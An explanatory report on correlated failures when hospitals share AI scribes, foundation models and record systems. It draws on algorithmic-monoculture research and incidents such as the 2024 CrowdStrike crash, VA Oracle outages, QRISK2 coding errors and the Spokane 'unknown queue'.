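# System-wide errors when many institutions depend on the same AI infrastructure

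## What does it mean for many institutions to fail together?

Correlated failure means that separate institutions fail together more often than they would if they failed independently. The problem is older than AI, since any two organizations that buy the same software or rent computers from the same company can lose them at the same time. AI adds another shared dependency. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a small number of general-purpose models, mostly from developers in the US and China, now underpin applications in health care, finance, education and other fields, and a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it.

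### One visit, five layers

Suppose two hospitals in the same city use different electronic health record (EHR) systems, the software in which clinicians keep records and place orders. One buys its system from Epic and the other from Oracle Health. The hospitals look independent because a bad Epic update cannot affect the one that uses Oracle. But both have bought the same ambient scribe, an AI tool that listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note.

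Real hospitals are in this position. Abridge (2026), which makes such a scribe, reports that its product works with the record systems Epic, Oracle Health and athenahealth, and that more than 300 health systems use it for over 100 million conversations a year. Microsoft's competing scribe, Dragon Copilot, also comes as a standalone app, and Microsoft tells users of that version to transfer the finished note by hand into whichever EHR they have.

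A 70-year-old woman comes to the Epic hospital because she feels dizzy. She takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and recently started taking ibuprofen for a sore knee, a combination that raises the risk of bleeding. The doctor tells her to stop the ibuprofen and orders a blood test. A phone on the desk records the conversation and sends the audio to a cloud service, which runs on computers in a supplier's data center. Speech-recognition software there turns the audio into a transcript, and a large language model turns the transcript into a draft note. The application, which is the product the hospital bought, supplies the model's instructions, screens its inputs and outputs, and lays out the draft. The doctor reads, corrects and signs the draft, and the note goes into the EHR. The order for the blood test may take the same route. Microsoft advertises that Dragon Copilot captures more than a dozen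 types of order from the conversation and, with supported EHRs, enters them directly. The last component is the hospital's own settings, which include note templates, rules for when a warning appears, and data mappings, the tables that match a laboratory's code for a test to the code the EHR expects.

Microsoft's *Transparency whitepaper* describes the middle of this chain in unusual detail. Dragon Copilot runs in the cloud and uses language models through Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for renting OpenAI's models. Filters check text entering and leaving the model for content such as violence, sex and self-harm. Clinicians have to write about these subjects, so Microsoft maintains a list of words that the filters must let through. The company warns of transcription errors and of summaries with "omitted findings or hallucinated details", and it requires the clinician to review every note.

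The faults in this table are hypothetical, but each belongs to a layer that the visit passed through.

| Layer | A possible fault | Who would share it | What staff would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service | A data center loses its network connection | Every customer of that data center, inside medicine or outside it | Recordings do not upload and no draft arrives |
| Foundation model | A new version sometimes drops the word "stop" before the name of a drug | Every product that runs on that version, including rival scribes | Nothing, unless a doctor catches the mistake in a draft |
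| Application | An update to the word filter removes a patient's account of self-harm | Every hospital with that scribe, whatever its EHR | A note that reads well and lacks a paragraph |
| EHR | A new release disables the warning about warfarin with ibuprofen | Hospitals on the same release, with or without an AI scribe | Nothing, because the warning never appears |
| Local settings | A data mapping files one blood test under the name of another | Usually one hospital, or several that copied the same settings | A plausible result in the wrong place |

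The two hospitals use different record systems, so neither is exposed to faults in the other's EHR. But they share the cloud, the model and the application, and they may not know how much they share. Two scribes from different companies can run on the same foundation model, which a hospital couldn't tell from their brand names. One model can also be built on another. Abridge is working with the chip company Nvidia to build its own model for clinical conversations, starting from Nvidia's Nemotron models, which other developers can also build on.

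Hospitals can make similar mistakes even in the parts of an EHR that they configure themselves. *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* points out that modern EHRs leave a great deal for each hospital to configure. Similar alert malfunctions still tend to occur across health care organizations. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* attributes this pattern to hospitals all responding to the same new clinical guidelines and software releases.

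### Common causes and monocultures

A common cause is a single fault or event that makes several systems fail. Nuclear engineers take the idea seriously because a reactor's backup equipment gives little protection if one fault can disable all of it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* defines a common-cause failure as one in which a shared cause disables at least two parts of a plant, which can be buildings, whole systems or single components. The parts can fail in different ways. In one of the glossary's examples, a plugged radiator keeps one emergency diesel generator from starting, while another generator with the same problem starts and then stops running.

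AI scribes could fail in the same confusing way. Suppose the model mishandles the word "stop" when a doctor tells a patient to stop taking ibuprofen. At the Epic hospital, where the template asks for a brief plan, the note might omit the instruction. At the Oracle hospital, where the template asks for a full list of medicines, the note might list ibuprofen as a drug the patient should keep taking. Safety officers who compared the two notes could easily conclude that the errors were unrelated.

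Failures can also be correlated without any single fault behind them, and monoculture helps explain how. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop if every field holds the same plant. In an interview with Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, Kathleen Creel, a philosopher who studies algorithmic decisions, distinguished two forms. In the strong form, "the same algorithm dominates a sector". In the weaker form, which Creel considers more typical, developers build their algorithms in similar ways from similar data, so the algorithms produce similar decisions. If nearly every hospital bought the same scribe, that would be the strong form. Ten rival scribes with much the same training data would be the weaker form, which is harder to see because a list of suppliers would suggest plenty of variety. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes how companies keep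 adopting the same base models, training data and designs, which makes the products they build on them alike.

Hiring falls somewhere between the two. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined 4 million job applications screened by a single vendor's algorithms. Bana told Smith that the employers used 42 different models. Even so, among people who applied to ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% for all ten, which is more than chance would produce.

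A foundation model makes both forms of monoculture more likely. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) for a model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is incomplete in itself but serves as the common basis for many others. They also warned that every adapted model inherits the defects of the one beneath it. Later experiments suggest that this inheritance is less automatic. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), sharing training data reliably made errors fall on the same individuals, but sharing a foundation model gave mixed results that depended a good deal on how developers had adapted it. Someone therefore has to measure whether two scribes built on the same model make the same mistakes.

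Researchers disagree about whether monoculture is bad. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed mathematically that when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall, even without a disaster and even if that algorithm is the more accurate choice for each of them alone. Raghavan was much less concerned five years later. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the common objection that monoculture shuts some people out everywhere mostly fails for hiring. If 100 candidates apply for 90 jobs, ten end up without work whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety, although using different algorithms changes which ten.

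That argument assumes a fixed number of jobs. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every employer instead hired anyone above a set score, applicants would do better with a variety of algorithms. Medicine is more like this, because one patient's correct diagnosis does not prevent another patient from getting one. A patient who seeks a second opinion has more to gain if the second clinic's software does not repeat the first clinic's mistake. Another of their points favors sharing and also applies to hospitals, which is that when outcomes depend on one algorithm, a fault in it may be easier to find and remove.

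### Why an average cannot show it

Buyers usually judge a system by its error rate or the share of time it is available. Neither number shows whether failures at different institutions coincide. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. Three companies are hiring from the same ten excellent candidates, and each wrongly rejects two of them, so each has an error rate of 20% whichever two it rejects. If all three reject the same two people, those two get no offers. If each rejects a different pair, six people are wrongly rejected once each, and all ten still get at least two offers.

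Suppose ten hospitals in one region each lose their record systems for one day in every hundred. If the outages never coincide, there are ten days on which one hospital is in trouble and the other nine can take its ambulances. If they always coincide, there is one day on which no hospital in the region has its records, and no outages on the other ninety-nine. Each hospital has 99% availability in both cases, so the average doesn't show whether the outages coincide. It also gives the tenth hospital to go down the same weight as the first, although losing the last working hospital is far worse for a patient in an ambulance.

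### Outages and silent errors

Dean Sittig and Hardeep Singh, who study the safety of health software, define error broadly. *Electronic Health Record-Related Safety Concerns* summarizes their definition as covering any case in which a system is unavailable, malfunctions, is used incorrectly, or interacts with another component in a way that makes data lost or wrong. For correlated failure, the most useful distinction is between outages and silent errors. Users notice an outage because the system stops or becomes unusable, but in a silent error the system keeps running and gives wrong results without warning.

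Shared failures differ most plainly in how easily people detect them. When a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed hospital computers in July 2024, staff could hardly miss it, but a heart-risk calculator called QRISK2 gave some English general practices wrong scores for years before anyone noticed. Doctors complain about warnings that appear too often, whereas *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development* observes that a warning that fails to appear can go unnoticed for long periods. The usual causes are mundane, such as a change to a data code or to a module outside the warning system. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* quotes a 2016 conclusion by Adam Wright and colleagues that malfunctions in this kind of software were widespread and that hospitals' methods of catching them before they reached users were inadequate.

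How long a failure lasts depends on how soon someone notices it. Everyone involved in an outage presses engineers to restore the service quickly, but a silent error can keep affecting new patients at every institution that has it until someone happens to find it. A small error that runs for five years may therefore do more harm than a total outage of five hours.

Outages and silent errors also need different remedies. In an outage, the hospital needs a way to carry on until the system returns. Engineers call a system's ability to lose some functions while continuing its essential work graceful degradation. Its purpose, according to TechTarget's *graceful degradation*, is to prevent catastrophic failure. A related term is "fail soft", which the *fail soft* entry from NIST, the US standards institute, defines as shutting down the affected functions that are not essential. In a hospital, the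 doctor can type the note if the scribe stops, and the ward can switch to paper if the EHR does. These measures do little against a silent error because they start only when somebody notices a problem. A backup copy doesn't help either, since it runs the same faulty code. Even after the code is repaired, staff must work out which patients received wrong results and whether any of them need different treatment.

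One fault can cause an outage and a silent error at the same time. If the link between a laboratory and the EHR breaks, the laboratory's technicians see an outage, while a doctor upstairs sees last week's potassium level on a screen that seems to work normally. With a scribe, the main protection against silent errors is the doctor's own reading of the draft, and Microsoft lists over-reliance on generated text among its concerns. A doctor may notice an invented symptom while reading, but can only catch an omitted instruction by remembering it from the visit.

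### Why health care is the test case

Health care has a long written record of failures in software that many institutions share. *Software-related challenges in Swedish healthcare through the lens of incident reports* estimates that such software has been integral to medicine for about three decades, and over that time investigators have published detailed accounts of its failures. The harm can also be counted. *Perceptual Gaps Between Clinicians and Technologists on Health Information Technology-Related Errors* notes that Pennsylvania's patient safety authority received 889 reports of medication errors that listed health software as a contributing factor in the first six months of 2016. The most common errors were omitted, wrong and extra doses. Hiring has no comparable record, and Bana told Smith that most vendors of hiring software keep their data private.

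People report what they notice, so the record probably represents outages better than silent errors. *Characterizing patient details-related challenges from health information technology-related incident reports* cites a review of 850 incidents in which human factors accounted for harm to patients four times as often as technical ones, so the record doesn't support the idea that faulty software causes most of the harm. Some of those human errors may well have started with a confusing screen, but faults that spread from a supplier to many hospitals are still only one part of what goes wrong with health software.

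AI scribes also differ from most of the software in that record. A conventional risk calculator applies fixed rules, so it repeats any error whenever it is given the same data, and an investigator can rerun it and count the patients affected. A language model can write two different notes from nearly the same conversation. A fault in the model might cause errors in one note in fifty at every hospital that uses it, too few for any one hospital to notice a pattern. However, doctors are supposed to read each note before signing it, whereas few ever rechecked a risk score by hand. It is therefore an open question how well three decades of failures in shared hospital software predict what will happen when hospitals share an AI model.

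## What happens when shared hospital software stops working?

The clearest recent example is the CrowdStrike failure of July 19, 2024. The company sent out a faulty update to Falcon, its program that watches computers for signs of an attack, and Windows computers crashed in hospitals, banks, airlines and government offices around the world.

### How one small file crashed so many computers

CrowdStrike updates Falcon by releasing new versions of the program and, between releases, sending out small files that describe suspicious behavior to look for. These files let CrowdStrike respond to new methods of attack without rewriting the program. The faulty update was one of these files. Falcon also contains AI models, but they played no part in the crash.

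According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the fault dated from February 2024, when the company added a new type of file for detecting attackers who misuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. The file type was defined to compare 21 values with patterns, but Falcon, the program on each computer, supplied only 20. For months this caused no problem because every file had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st position, so Falcon never looked for the missing value. The file released on July 19 had a specific pattern there. When Falcon tried to read a 21st value, it ran past the end of its list into memory it should not have accessed, and crashed.

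When an ordinary program has this error, it closes and the rest of the computer keeps running. But part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so that it can monitor activity across the whole machine. An error in the kernel crashes the entire computer.

CrowdStrike tested the new type of file, but its checks missed the fault. The automated tests used 12 cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st position. On July 19 a validation program approved the new file because it was written on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values. Several earlier files of the same type had already worked on customers' computers. Microsoft's certification tests cover each new version of Falcon together with the files that are current at the time, so they couldn't catch a fault in a file that CrowdStrike wrote months later.

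The bug made each computer crash, but so many crashed together because CrowdStrike sent the file to millions of them at once, without trying it on a small group first. Hospitals with different record systems, owners and IT departments all received it within hours because they all ran Windows and Falcon. There is good reason to send security updates quickly, since customers are exposed to new attacks until they receive them. CrowdStrike nevertheless now sends new files to progressively larger groups of computers, pausing before each step, and lets customers choose when and where to install them. Releasing the faulty file this way would probably have confined the crashes to the first group.

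CrowdStrike could correct the file on its own servers, but a computer that keeps crashing cannot download the correction. Falcon starts very early when a computer is switched on, so that it can catch malicious programs that also start early. As a result, many machines crashed again each time someone restarted them. Someone had to go to each affected computer and fix it by hand, which was slow in hospitals because their computers are spread across wards, laboratories and operating rooms. CrowdStrike reports that about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online by the evening of July 29, ten days after the crashes began. That figure covers customers in every industry, so it doesn't show how soon hospitals recovered.

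### How many hospitals went down?

On the day of the failure, the American Hospital Association (2024) told its members that the effects varied widely. Some hospitals had noticed little or no effect, while others were delaying or cancelling procedures or sending patients elsewhere. Some were affected only indirectly, because their local emergency call center was down.

A count of the disruptions came a year later, in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of California, San Diego. The researchers were already scanning hospitals' internet connections for signs of ransomware, which criminals use to lock an organization's computers and demand payment. They could therefore compare the two weeks before the July 19 failure with the day itself and the two weeks after. All the hospitals in the study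 used Epic's record system.

The team scanned in two ways. Every three hours, a program contacted each hospital's public internet addresses and counted how many replied. If the count differed from that hospital's recent average by at least two standard deviations (a measure of how much the count normally varies), the researchers recorded a disruption. Every two and a half hours, another program sent a request to the hospital's FHIR end point, the web address where its EHR answers outside requests, such as those from a patient's phone app. FHIR is a standard format for exchanging health records.

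Of 2,232 hospitals with usable data, 759 (34.0%) showed a disruption immediately after the update. The address scans alone identified 460 of these hospitals, the FHIR requests alone identified another 206, and both methods identified the remaining 93. The small overlap suggests that the methods detected disruptions in different parts of a hospital's technology, and that either one alone would have missed many affected hospitals.

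The study's most persuasive evidence is its comparison with ordinary days. The FHIR scans recorded an average of 6.0 failures a day in the two weeks before the update, 128 on July 19, and an average of 10.5 a day afterwards. If hospitals failed independently, a day like July 19 would almost never happen, so the spike is a direct measurement of correlated failure.

Tully and colleagues found disruptions to 1,098 separate services. Four researchers then tried to identify them by visiting web pages, reading their code and searching for traces online. They judged that 239 services, or 21.8%, directly affected patients, including systems for viewing scans, fetal monitors and the portals staff use to look up records. Another 169 supported hospital operations, such as staff schedules and networked printers, and 58 supported research. The largest group, 631 services, included both pages unrelated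 to care, such as a donation site, and services the researchers could not identify. The figure of 239 may therefore be too low, and the total of 1,098 includes many services whose disruption would not have affected patients.

Most disruptions were short. Among the 52 health care organizations whose FHIR end points failed, the median downtime was 5.1 hours. In the address scans, 58.1% of disruptions ended within six hours and 7.8% lasted more than 48 hours. The article presents those two percentages as shares of services, but they fit only a total of about 553, the number of hospitals the scans flagged.

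If a hospital system stops answering scans from the internet, something has probably gone wrong with it, but staff inside may still be able to reach it by another route. Scans can also miss failures, because a crashed computer at a nurses' station sits behind the hospital's firewall, where a scan may not reach it. Cloud services are also hard to measure this way, according to the study. The study includes a comparison with ordinary days for the FHIR requests but not for the address scans. Some of the 553 hospitals would presumably have crossed the threshold on any other Friday.

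CrowdStrike rejected the study as "junk science" in a statement to Fierce Healthcare, reported in *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* (2025). The company objected that the researchers had not checked with the hospitals whether they used Windows, whether they had installed Falcon, or whether the unanswered requests meant downtime. It also repeated its apology to those affected. The objection is fair for any single hospital in the count, since a Falcon crash and a broken router look the same in a scan. It is much weaker against the jump from 6 failures a day to 128, which needs a common cause, and nobody has proposed a better one than the update. CrowdStrike tracks how many Falcon installations are online, so it could probably settle much of the dispute by publishing its count for hospitals. Until then, 759 is a rough estimate of how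 many hospitals had a detectable problem, not of how many stopped treating patients.

### A record system and a payment company

The Falcon update took down systems at hospitals that had little else in common. Other hospitals share an electronic health record (EHR) system. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) is moving its hospitals to an Oracle EHR that the Department of Defense, the Coast Guard and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration also use. The shared system is attractive because a soldier's records can move with them from military hospitals into veterans' care.

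On the morning of March 4, 2025, that system froze. Fierce Healthcare's *VA plans to accelerate Oracle EHR rollout* reports that users noticed the problem at 8:37 a.m. Eastern time and regained full access about five and a half hours later, at 2:05 p.m., after Oracle had restarted the system. The VA attributed the outage to a database performance problem. Hale's *Major Oracle outage hits US Federal health record systems* reports that it affected every user at all four agencies, including six VA medical centers in Washington, Oregon, Ohio and Illinois. Becker's Hospital Review's *VA Oracle Health EHR outage affects 6 medical centers* reports that 26 community clinics were also affected. The hospitals in Spokane, Washington, and Columbus, Ohio, lost access to their records at the same minute, even though they are some 2,000 miles apart and unlikely to share a power cut or a storm.

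Becker's Hospital Review's *VA, Defense Department EHR outage affects 95,000 clinicians* covers an earlier failure, from when the supplier was still called Cerner. TechTarget's *Oracle Database Failure Prompts VA Cerner EHR System Outage* reports that another outage, which lasted about two hours, began when one of three Oracle databases failed, and that users at the VA, the Department of Defense and the Coast Guard lost access.

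Oracle's own account is more favorable. Verma (2025) testified to Congress that the company had met its contractual requirement for time without outages in 25 of the 29 months from July 2023 to November 2025, with March 2025 among the four exceptions. The two accounts can both be true, because an outage of five and a half hours still leaves a system available for 99.3% of March, and a monthly percentage doesn't show that six hospitals went down together. When the outage happened, the VA planned to bring the system to 13 more sites in 2026 and hoped to reach all its medical facilities as early as 2031, so each failure would affect more hospitals even if failures became no more frequent.

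A hospital can also suffer when its own software works but an outside company's fails. Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the insurance group UnitedHealth, sends hospitals' bills to insurers. In February 2024 a ransomware attack shut it down. Doctors could still open records and order drugs, but hospitals that relied on Change lost their usual way of getting paid. A second EHR or perfect backups would not have helped, because the failure was outside the hospital. Tully and colleagues cite the attack as an example of how the failure of one company with a large market share can cause national disruption.

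The Change Healthcare hack affected the federal medical center in North Chicago, which was about to switch to the Oracle system. Awesome Capital's *Change Healthcare hack delays Oracle Health VA EHR testing* (2025) summarizes a report by the VA's inspector general, which found that the VA and Oracle put off testing the billing connection until the new EHR was already in use. A year later, the hospital was one of six that lost access to their records in the Oracle outage. Within thirteen months, failures in different shared systems run by two unrelated companies had disrupted the hospital, and its own staff could not have prevented either one.

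### What an outage does to patients

Failed computers are easier to count than harmed patients. A hospital that loses its software switches to downtime procedures, and whether anyone is harmed depends on how well those procedures work, how busy the hospital is and how long the outage lasts. Researchers also rarely have measurements from before an outage, because nobody knows when one is coming.

*Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* (Wretborn, Ekelund and Wilhelms, 2019) reports on an outage in Sweden that happened while the researchers were surveying emergency staff around a planned software update in November 2017. The update was supposed to take 44 hours, but the new version needed more server capacity than the region had, and three hospitals that shared the record system went without it for a total of 96 hours. Clinical staff had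 suggested a full-scale test beforehand, but the organization had turned this down, mainly for lack of resources.

Staff rated their workload from 1 to 6 at set times each day, and the researchers treated a rating of 4 or more as high. They also measured how long patients stayed in the emergency department.

| Emergency department | Substitute for the electronic patient list | Median stay, normal days | Median stay, downtime | High workload ratings, normal days | High workload ratings, downtime |
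|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linköping, regional trauma center | A simple digital list on the local network | 3 h 56 min | 4 h 15 min | 28.5% | 38.4% |
| Norrköping, urban hospital | None | 3 h 34 min | 4 h 50 min | Not collected | Not collected |
| Motala, rural hospital | A whiteboard | 2 h 47 min | 2 h 51 min | 22.9% | 41.0% |

Norrköping was the worst affected. Patients per bed rose from 0.71 to 1.59, and the department was so stretched that it stopped collecting workload ratings. Neither the number of patients arriving nor the share doctors admitted had risen at any of the three hospitals. In Motala, patients stayed hardly any longer than usual, but high workload ratings nearly doubled. Staff there seem to have made up for the failure by working harder, which would not have been visible from waiting times alone.

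Wretborn and colleagues suspect that the digital list and the whiteboard, together with extra staff, explain the difference, but three hospitals are too few to prove it. Motala's department is also small enough for staff to see most of it at a glance. The study pools the planned downtime with the breakdown, so it probably understates the effect of a completely unexpected failure. Other research links crowded emergency departments to higher mortality, but this study measured only crowding and could not show whether any patient in the three hospitals did worse.

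In 2016, a laboratory computer system broke down for three weeks at an English hospital that also ran blood tests and other laboratory work for a neighboring hospital. The system normally handled about 2,000 samples a day and served more than 60 general practices. Two to five months later, Scantlebury, Sheard and colleagues interviewed 16 doctors, nurses, managers and other staff at the neighboring hospital for *What are the implications for patient safety and experience* (2021).

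Staff recalled that the outage disrupted care, although the hospital had reviewed its incident reports and concluded that no one was harmed. Patients, some of them sitting on the floor, waited six to eight hours for blood results that normally took up to two. Surgeons postponed planned operations that might need a transfusion. A junior doctor described giving patients intravenous fluids that they may not have needed, because without earlier results nobody could tell whether an abnormal kidney test was normal for that person. A pathologist recalled a patient who received unnecessary treatment in the confusion, while the computer's usual checks on samples were missing, but who came to no harm.

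Senior doctors were calmer about the outage than junior ones. Several thought that their colleagues ordered too many tests anyway, and one surgeon said that "we might have to start using our brains and judgement". They may have been right about the tests, but confidence after an event that turned out well is weak evidence of safety, and experienced doctors had trained when large batches of tests were not available. The official finding of no harm also relies on incidents that staff took the time to report during three very busy weeks. The pathologist's story shows how an outage can lead to errors that are much harder to notice than the outage itself, because the software that stops is often what checks for mistakes.

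Neither study provides much information about what happened to patients after they left the department or the ward. Harrison, Siwani, Pickering and colleagues did a larger study of surgery. They looked back over six years of adult surgical patients who had spent more than a day in the hospital, and compared those exposed to an EHR outage of more than an hour with those who weren't, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Clinical impact of intraoperative electronic health record downtime on surgical patients* (2019), a summary on a US government patient safety site. *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use*, a review of EHR research by Tsai, Eghdam and colleagues (2020), reports that patients exposed to an outage spent 1.10 times as long in the operating room and 1.04 times as long in the hospital afterwards. For a three-hour operation followed by a five-day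 stay, that would mean about 18 extra minutes in the operating room and five extra hours in the hospital.

Those effects are modest, and the outages may not have caused all of them. A long operation is more likely to overlap with an outage than a short one, so unless the analysis corrected for this, outages would be associated with longer operations even if they slowed nobody down. The study found no significant link with death within 30 days, but deaths after surgery are uncommon enough that even a study of this length could miss a small increase.

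The strongest evidence on deaths comes from cyberattacks. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 59 studies from 13 countries. One of these, by Neprash and colleagues, found that deaths in the hospital rose by 34% to 38% while ransomware had US hospitals' systems down. The same team estimated that between 2016 and 2021 the attacks killed 69 to 76 patients, about one a month, among those covered by Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for people over 65. The review also cites reports that a 2024 attack on Synnovis, a laboratory company, led to 170 cases of harm in the UK and one confirmed death.

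These figures don't carry over directly to an accident like the Falcon crash. Attackers try to disable as much as they can, and the damage takes far longer to undo. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a commentary on the CrowdStrike failure, reports that hospitals spend an average of more than 24 days on downtime procedures after a successful attack, whereas most of the disruptions that the San Diego team detected ended within hours. The review's total of 316 harms is also uncertain, because more than half came from Reddit posts, which clinicians on the team read for relevance but could not check against medical records. Still, a doctor who can't see a patient's allergies is in the same position whether a criminal or a careless update caused the problem. The cyberattack studies at least show that the loss of hospital software can kill people if it goes on long enough. Nobody has shown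 or ruled out that short accidental outages can do the same. Tully and colleagues measured disruption to computers rather than harm to patients, and they acknowledge that there is a lack of clinical outcome data that would apply across hospitals.

Most of this research also concerns disruptions at one hospital or in one region while others kept working. In two of the studies that Straw and colleagues review, patients shifted from the attacked hospital to nearby emergency departments, which became more crowded. Another study followed people who had cardiac arrests outside a hospital and were taken to hospitals near an attacked one. The share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% during the attack, even though these hospitals' own computers were working. Cardiac arrests are rare enough at any one hospital that a few patients can change this percentage a lot, but even a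 much smaller drop would be serious.

If a shared layer fails, those neighboring hospitals may be down as well. This is a bigger problem in rural areas, where hospitals are farther apart. Neprash and colleagues found that, with only one hospital down, the nearest hospital not under attack was four to seven times as far from an attacked rural hospital as from an attacked urban one.

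## How does one software mistake go unnoticed across many clinics?

Four well-documented silent errors, from England and the United States, lasted for months or years while the software seemed to work normally. In England, a faulty table for translating medical codes gave patients the wrong heart-risk scores. At a veterans' hospital in Spokane, Washington, doctors' orders went to a list that nobody knew about. The same hospital's new record system sent wrong drug codes to a database that other veterans' hospitals relied on. An algorithm that chose patients for extra care predicted their costs well but was poor at predicting their illnesses.

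### Wrong codes in a heart-risk calculator

QRISK2 is a formula that estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. General practitioners (GPs) in England used it to help decide which patients to offer statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. ClinRisk developed the calculator, and the software company TPP built it into SystmOne, the record system it supplies to general practices.

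The built-in version saved doctors time by filling in the form from the patient's record. It had to translate the record's codes, because QRISK2 and SystmOne used different sets for diagnoses and other medical facts. In Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), TPP said that some codes were already missing from the tool before TPP added it to SystmOne, and that mistakes in matching the two sets of codes made the problem worse.

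Suppose a patient had a condition that raises the risk of heart disease, but the translation table had no entry for its SystmOne code. The calculator would leave the box for that condition empty, and the formula would treat the patient as not having it. If the doctor cleared the form and typed in the details by hand, the calculator would not use the table. Geddes, in *QRISK2 review process*, a letter from NHS England to GPs, confirmed that scores from hand-typed data were correct and that the online version of QRISK2 was unaffected. The fault was so hard to find partly because anyone who tested the calculator by typing in an imaginary patient would have got the correct score.

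The wrong scores also looked plausible. A doctor can't tell by examining a patient whether the ten-year risk is 9% or 12%, and waiting ten years to find out would be too late to be useful. Some scores were too high and others too low, so a practice might not have noticed a change in its average. Comparing results with another SystmOne practice would not have helped, because both had the same table.

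Geddes wrote that TPP identified the errors in April 2016, but did not explain what prompted the company to look. According to Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*, GP leaders recalled pop-up messages about possible inaccuracies for some months before then. GPs learned the size of the problem on April 29. The first update covered only patients with scores since October 2015, although TPP later said that some of the faults dated from 2009. The calculator stayed in use until the MHRA, the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices, directed TPP to disable it. Pulse reported that the regulator would also look into whether the calculator should have stayed active for so long.

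TPP estimated that the error affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients, or about 100 at each of 2,600 practices. The MHRA (2016) judged the overall risk to them to be low. That is plausible, since most of the differences were small and a wrong score changes treatment only if the error moves it across a threshold. National guidance recommended offering statins to people whose risk stayed above 10% (20% before 2014) after they had tried changing their habits. Someone with a true risk of 11% and a score of 9% might have missed out on statins, but a score of 23% instead of 25% would not have changed a doctor's advice.

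A low average risk can still affect many people. TPP expected that GPs would need to see only a "handful" of patients whose scores had crossed a threshold. If that meant four or five at each practice, the total would be more than 10,000 people nationwide.

Nobody could work out exactly who had received the wrong treatment. TPP recalculated the scores from each patient's latest data, so some rose only because the patient was older. Patients already taking statins were harder to judge, because a corrected score below 10% could mean either that the drug had lowered it or that they had never needed the drug. NHS England's clinical directors suggested telling patients about this uncertainty and letting them choose whether to stay on statins or try stopping.

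### Orders that never arrived

On October 24, 2020, the Spokane hospital became the first VA hospital to switch to the EHR made by Cerner, which Oracle bought in 2022. The new system soon began losing orders for scans, appointments and other care. The fullest account is the VA Office of Inspector General's investigation, *The New Electronic Health Record’s Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events* (2022).

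To order a follow-up appointment, for example, a doctor had to choose a clinic from a menu. The menu listed every location at the hospital, including those that Cerner had not matched to that kind of order. If the doctor chose an unmatched location, the EHR accepted the order and indicated that it had gone through, but the order went to a list called the unknown queue and the clinic never received it.

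The queue was meant to catch orders that the software could not deliver, but Spokane's staff didn't know it existed and couldn't open it. The VA's old record system handled the same mistake better. It warned the doctor and refused the order, so the doctor would have lost only a few seconds choosing another location. The new system accepted the order without a warning, so the mistake went unnoticed.

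Patients noticed first, and some asked why nobody had scheduled their scans. On October 28, four days after the switch, a radiology technician reported the missing orders to Cerner, whose help desk found more than 2,000 of them the next day. Staff had to re-enter each one. The underlying design stayed the same, and by June 2021 more than 11,000 orders had gone to the queue. About 77% were for radiology, mostly X-rays.

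VA clinicians then assessed 1,286 cases and found that the delays had harmed patients in 149 of them. They classed the harm as major in two cases, moderate in 52 and minor in 95. In one of the major cases, a psychiatrist ordered a follow-up visit in four weeks for a homeless patient at risk of suicide, but the order went to the queue and nobody made the appointment. Six weeks after the first visit, the patient called a crisis line from a park, with a razor and a plan to use it, and was admitted to a psychiatric ward.

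"Minor" meant that the patient had no injury and needed no higher level of care. One patient in this group waited 14 months for an appointment about uncontrolled diabetes, and by then a doctor had diagnosed diabetic kidney disease. The inspector general did not claim that the delay caused the kidney disease, but the case suggests that the minor category included some serious problems.

The VA's deputy secretary disputed parts of the report, arguing that human error was the main reason orders went unfilled and that the radiology orders did not belong in the total. The second objection has some merit because some radiology staff could find their undelivered orders in a separate part of the system. Leaving out the radiology orders might reduce the figure of 11,000, but the VA's own clinicians identified the 149 cases of harm. The argument about human error is less convincing because the software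 offered doctors the wrong choices and then confirmed them.

Every version of Cerner's EHR had an option to turn on the unknown queue. Customers described problems with it on a Cerner help forum as early as 2014, and a Cerner leader told investigators that all the company's clients had the queue and worked through it. Those hospitals may have lost few orders, since a hospital that knows about the queue can check it every day. The inspector general counted orders only at VA hospitals, so the Spokane figures don't measure how often the queue harmed patients elsewhere.

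The watchdog found no evidence that Cerner had given the VA usable information about the queue before the switch. Cerner later produced a document stating that a VA leader had approved the queue's use in January 2020, but the leader and their supervisor both said they had not known about it. Spokane might not have had to discover the problem itself if there had been a system for passing one customer's safety reports on to the next.

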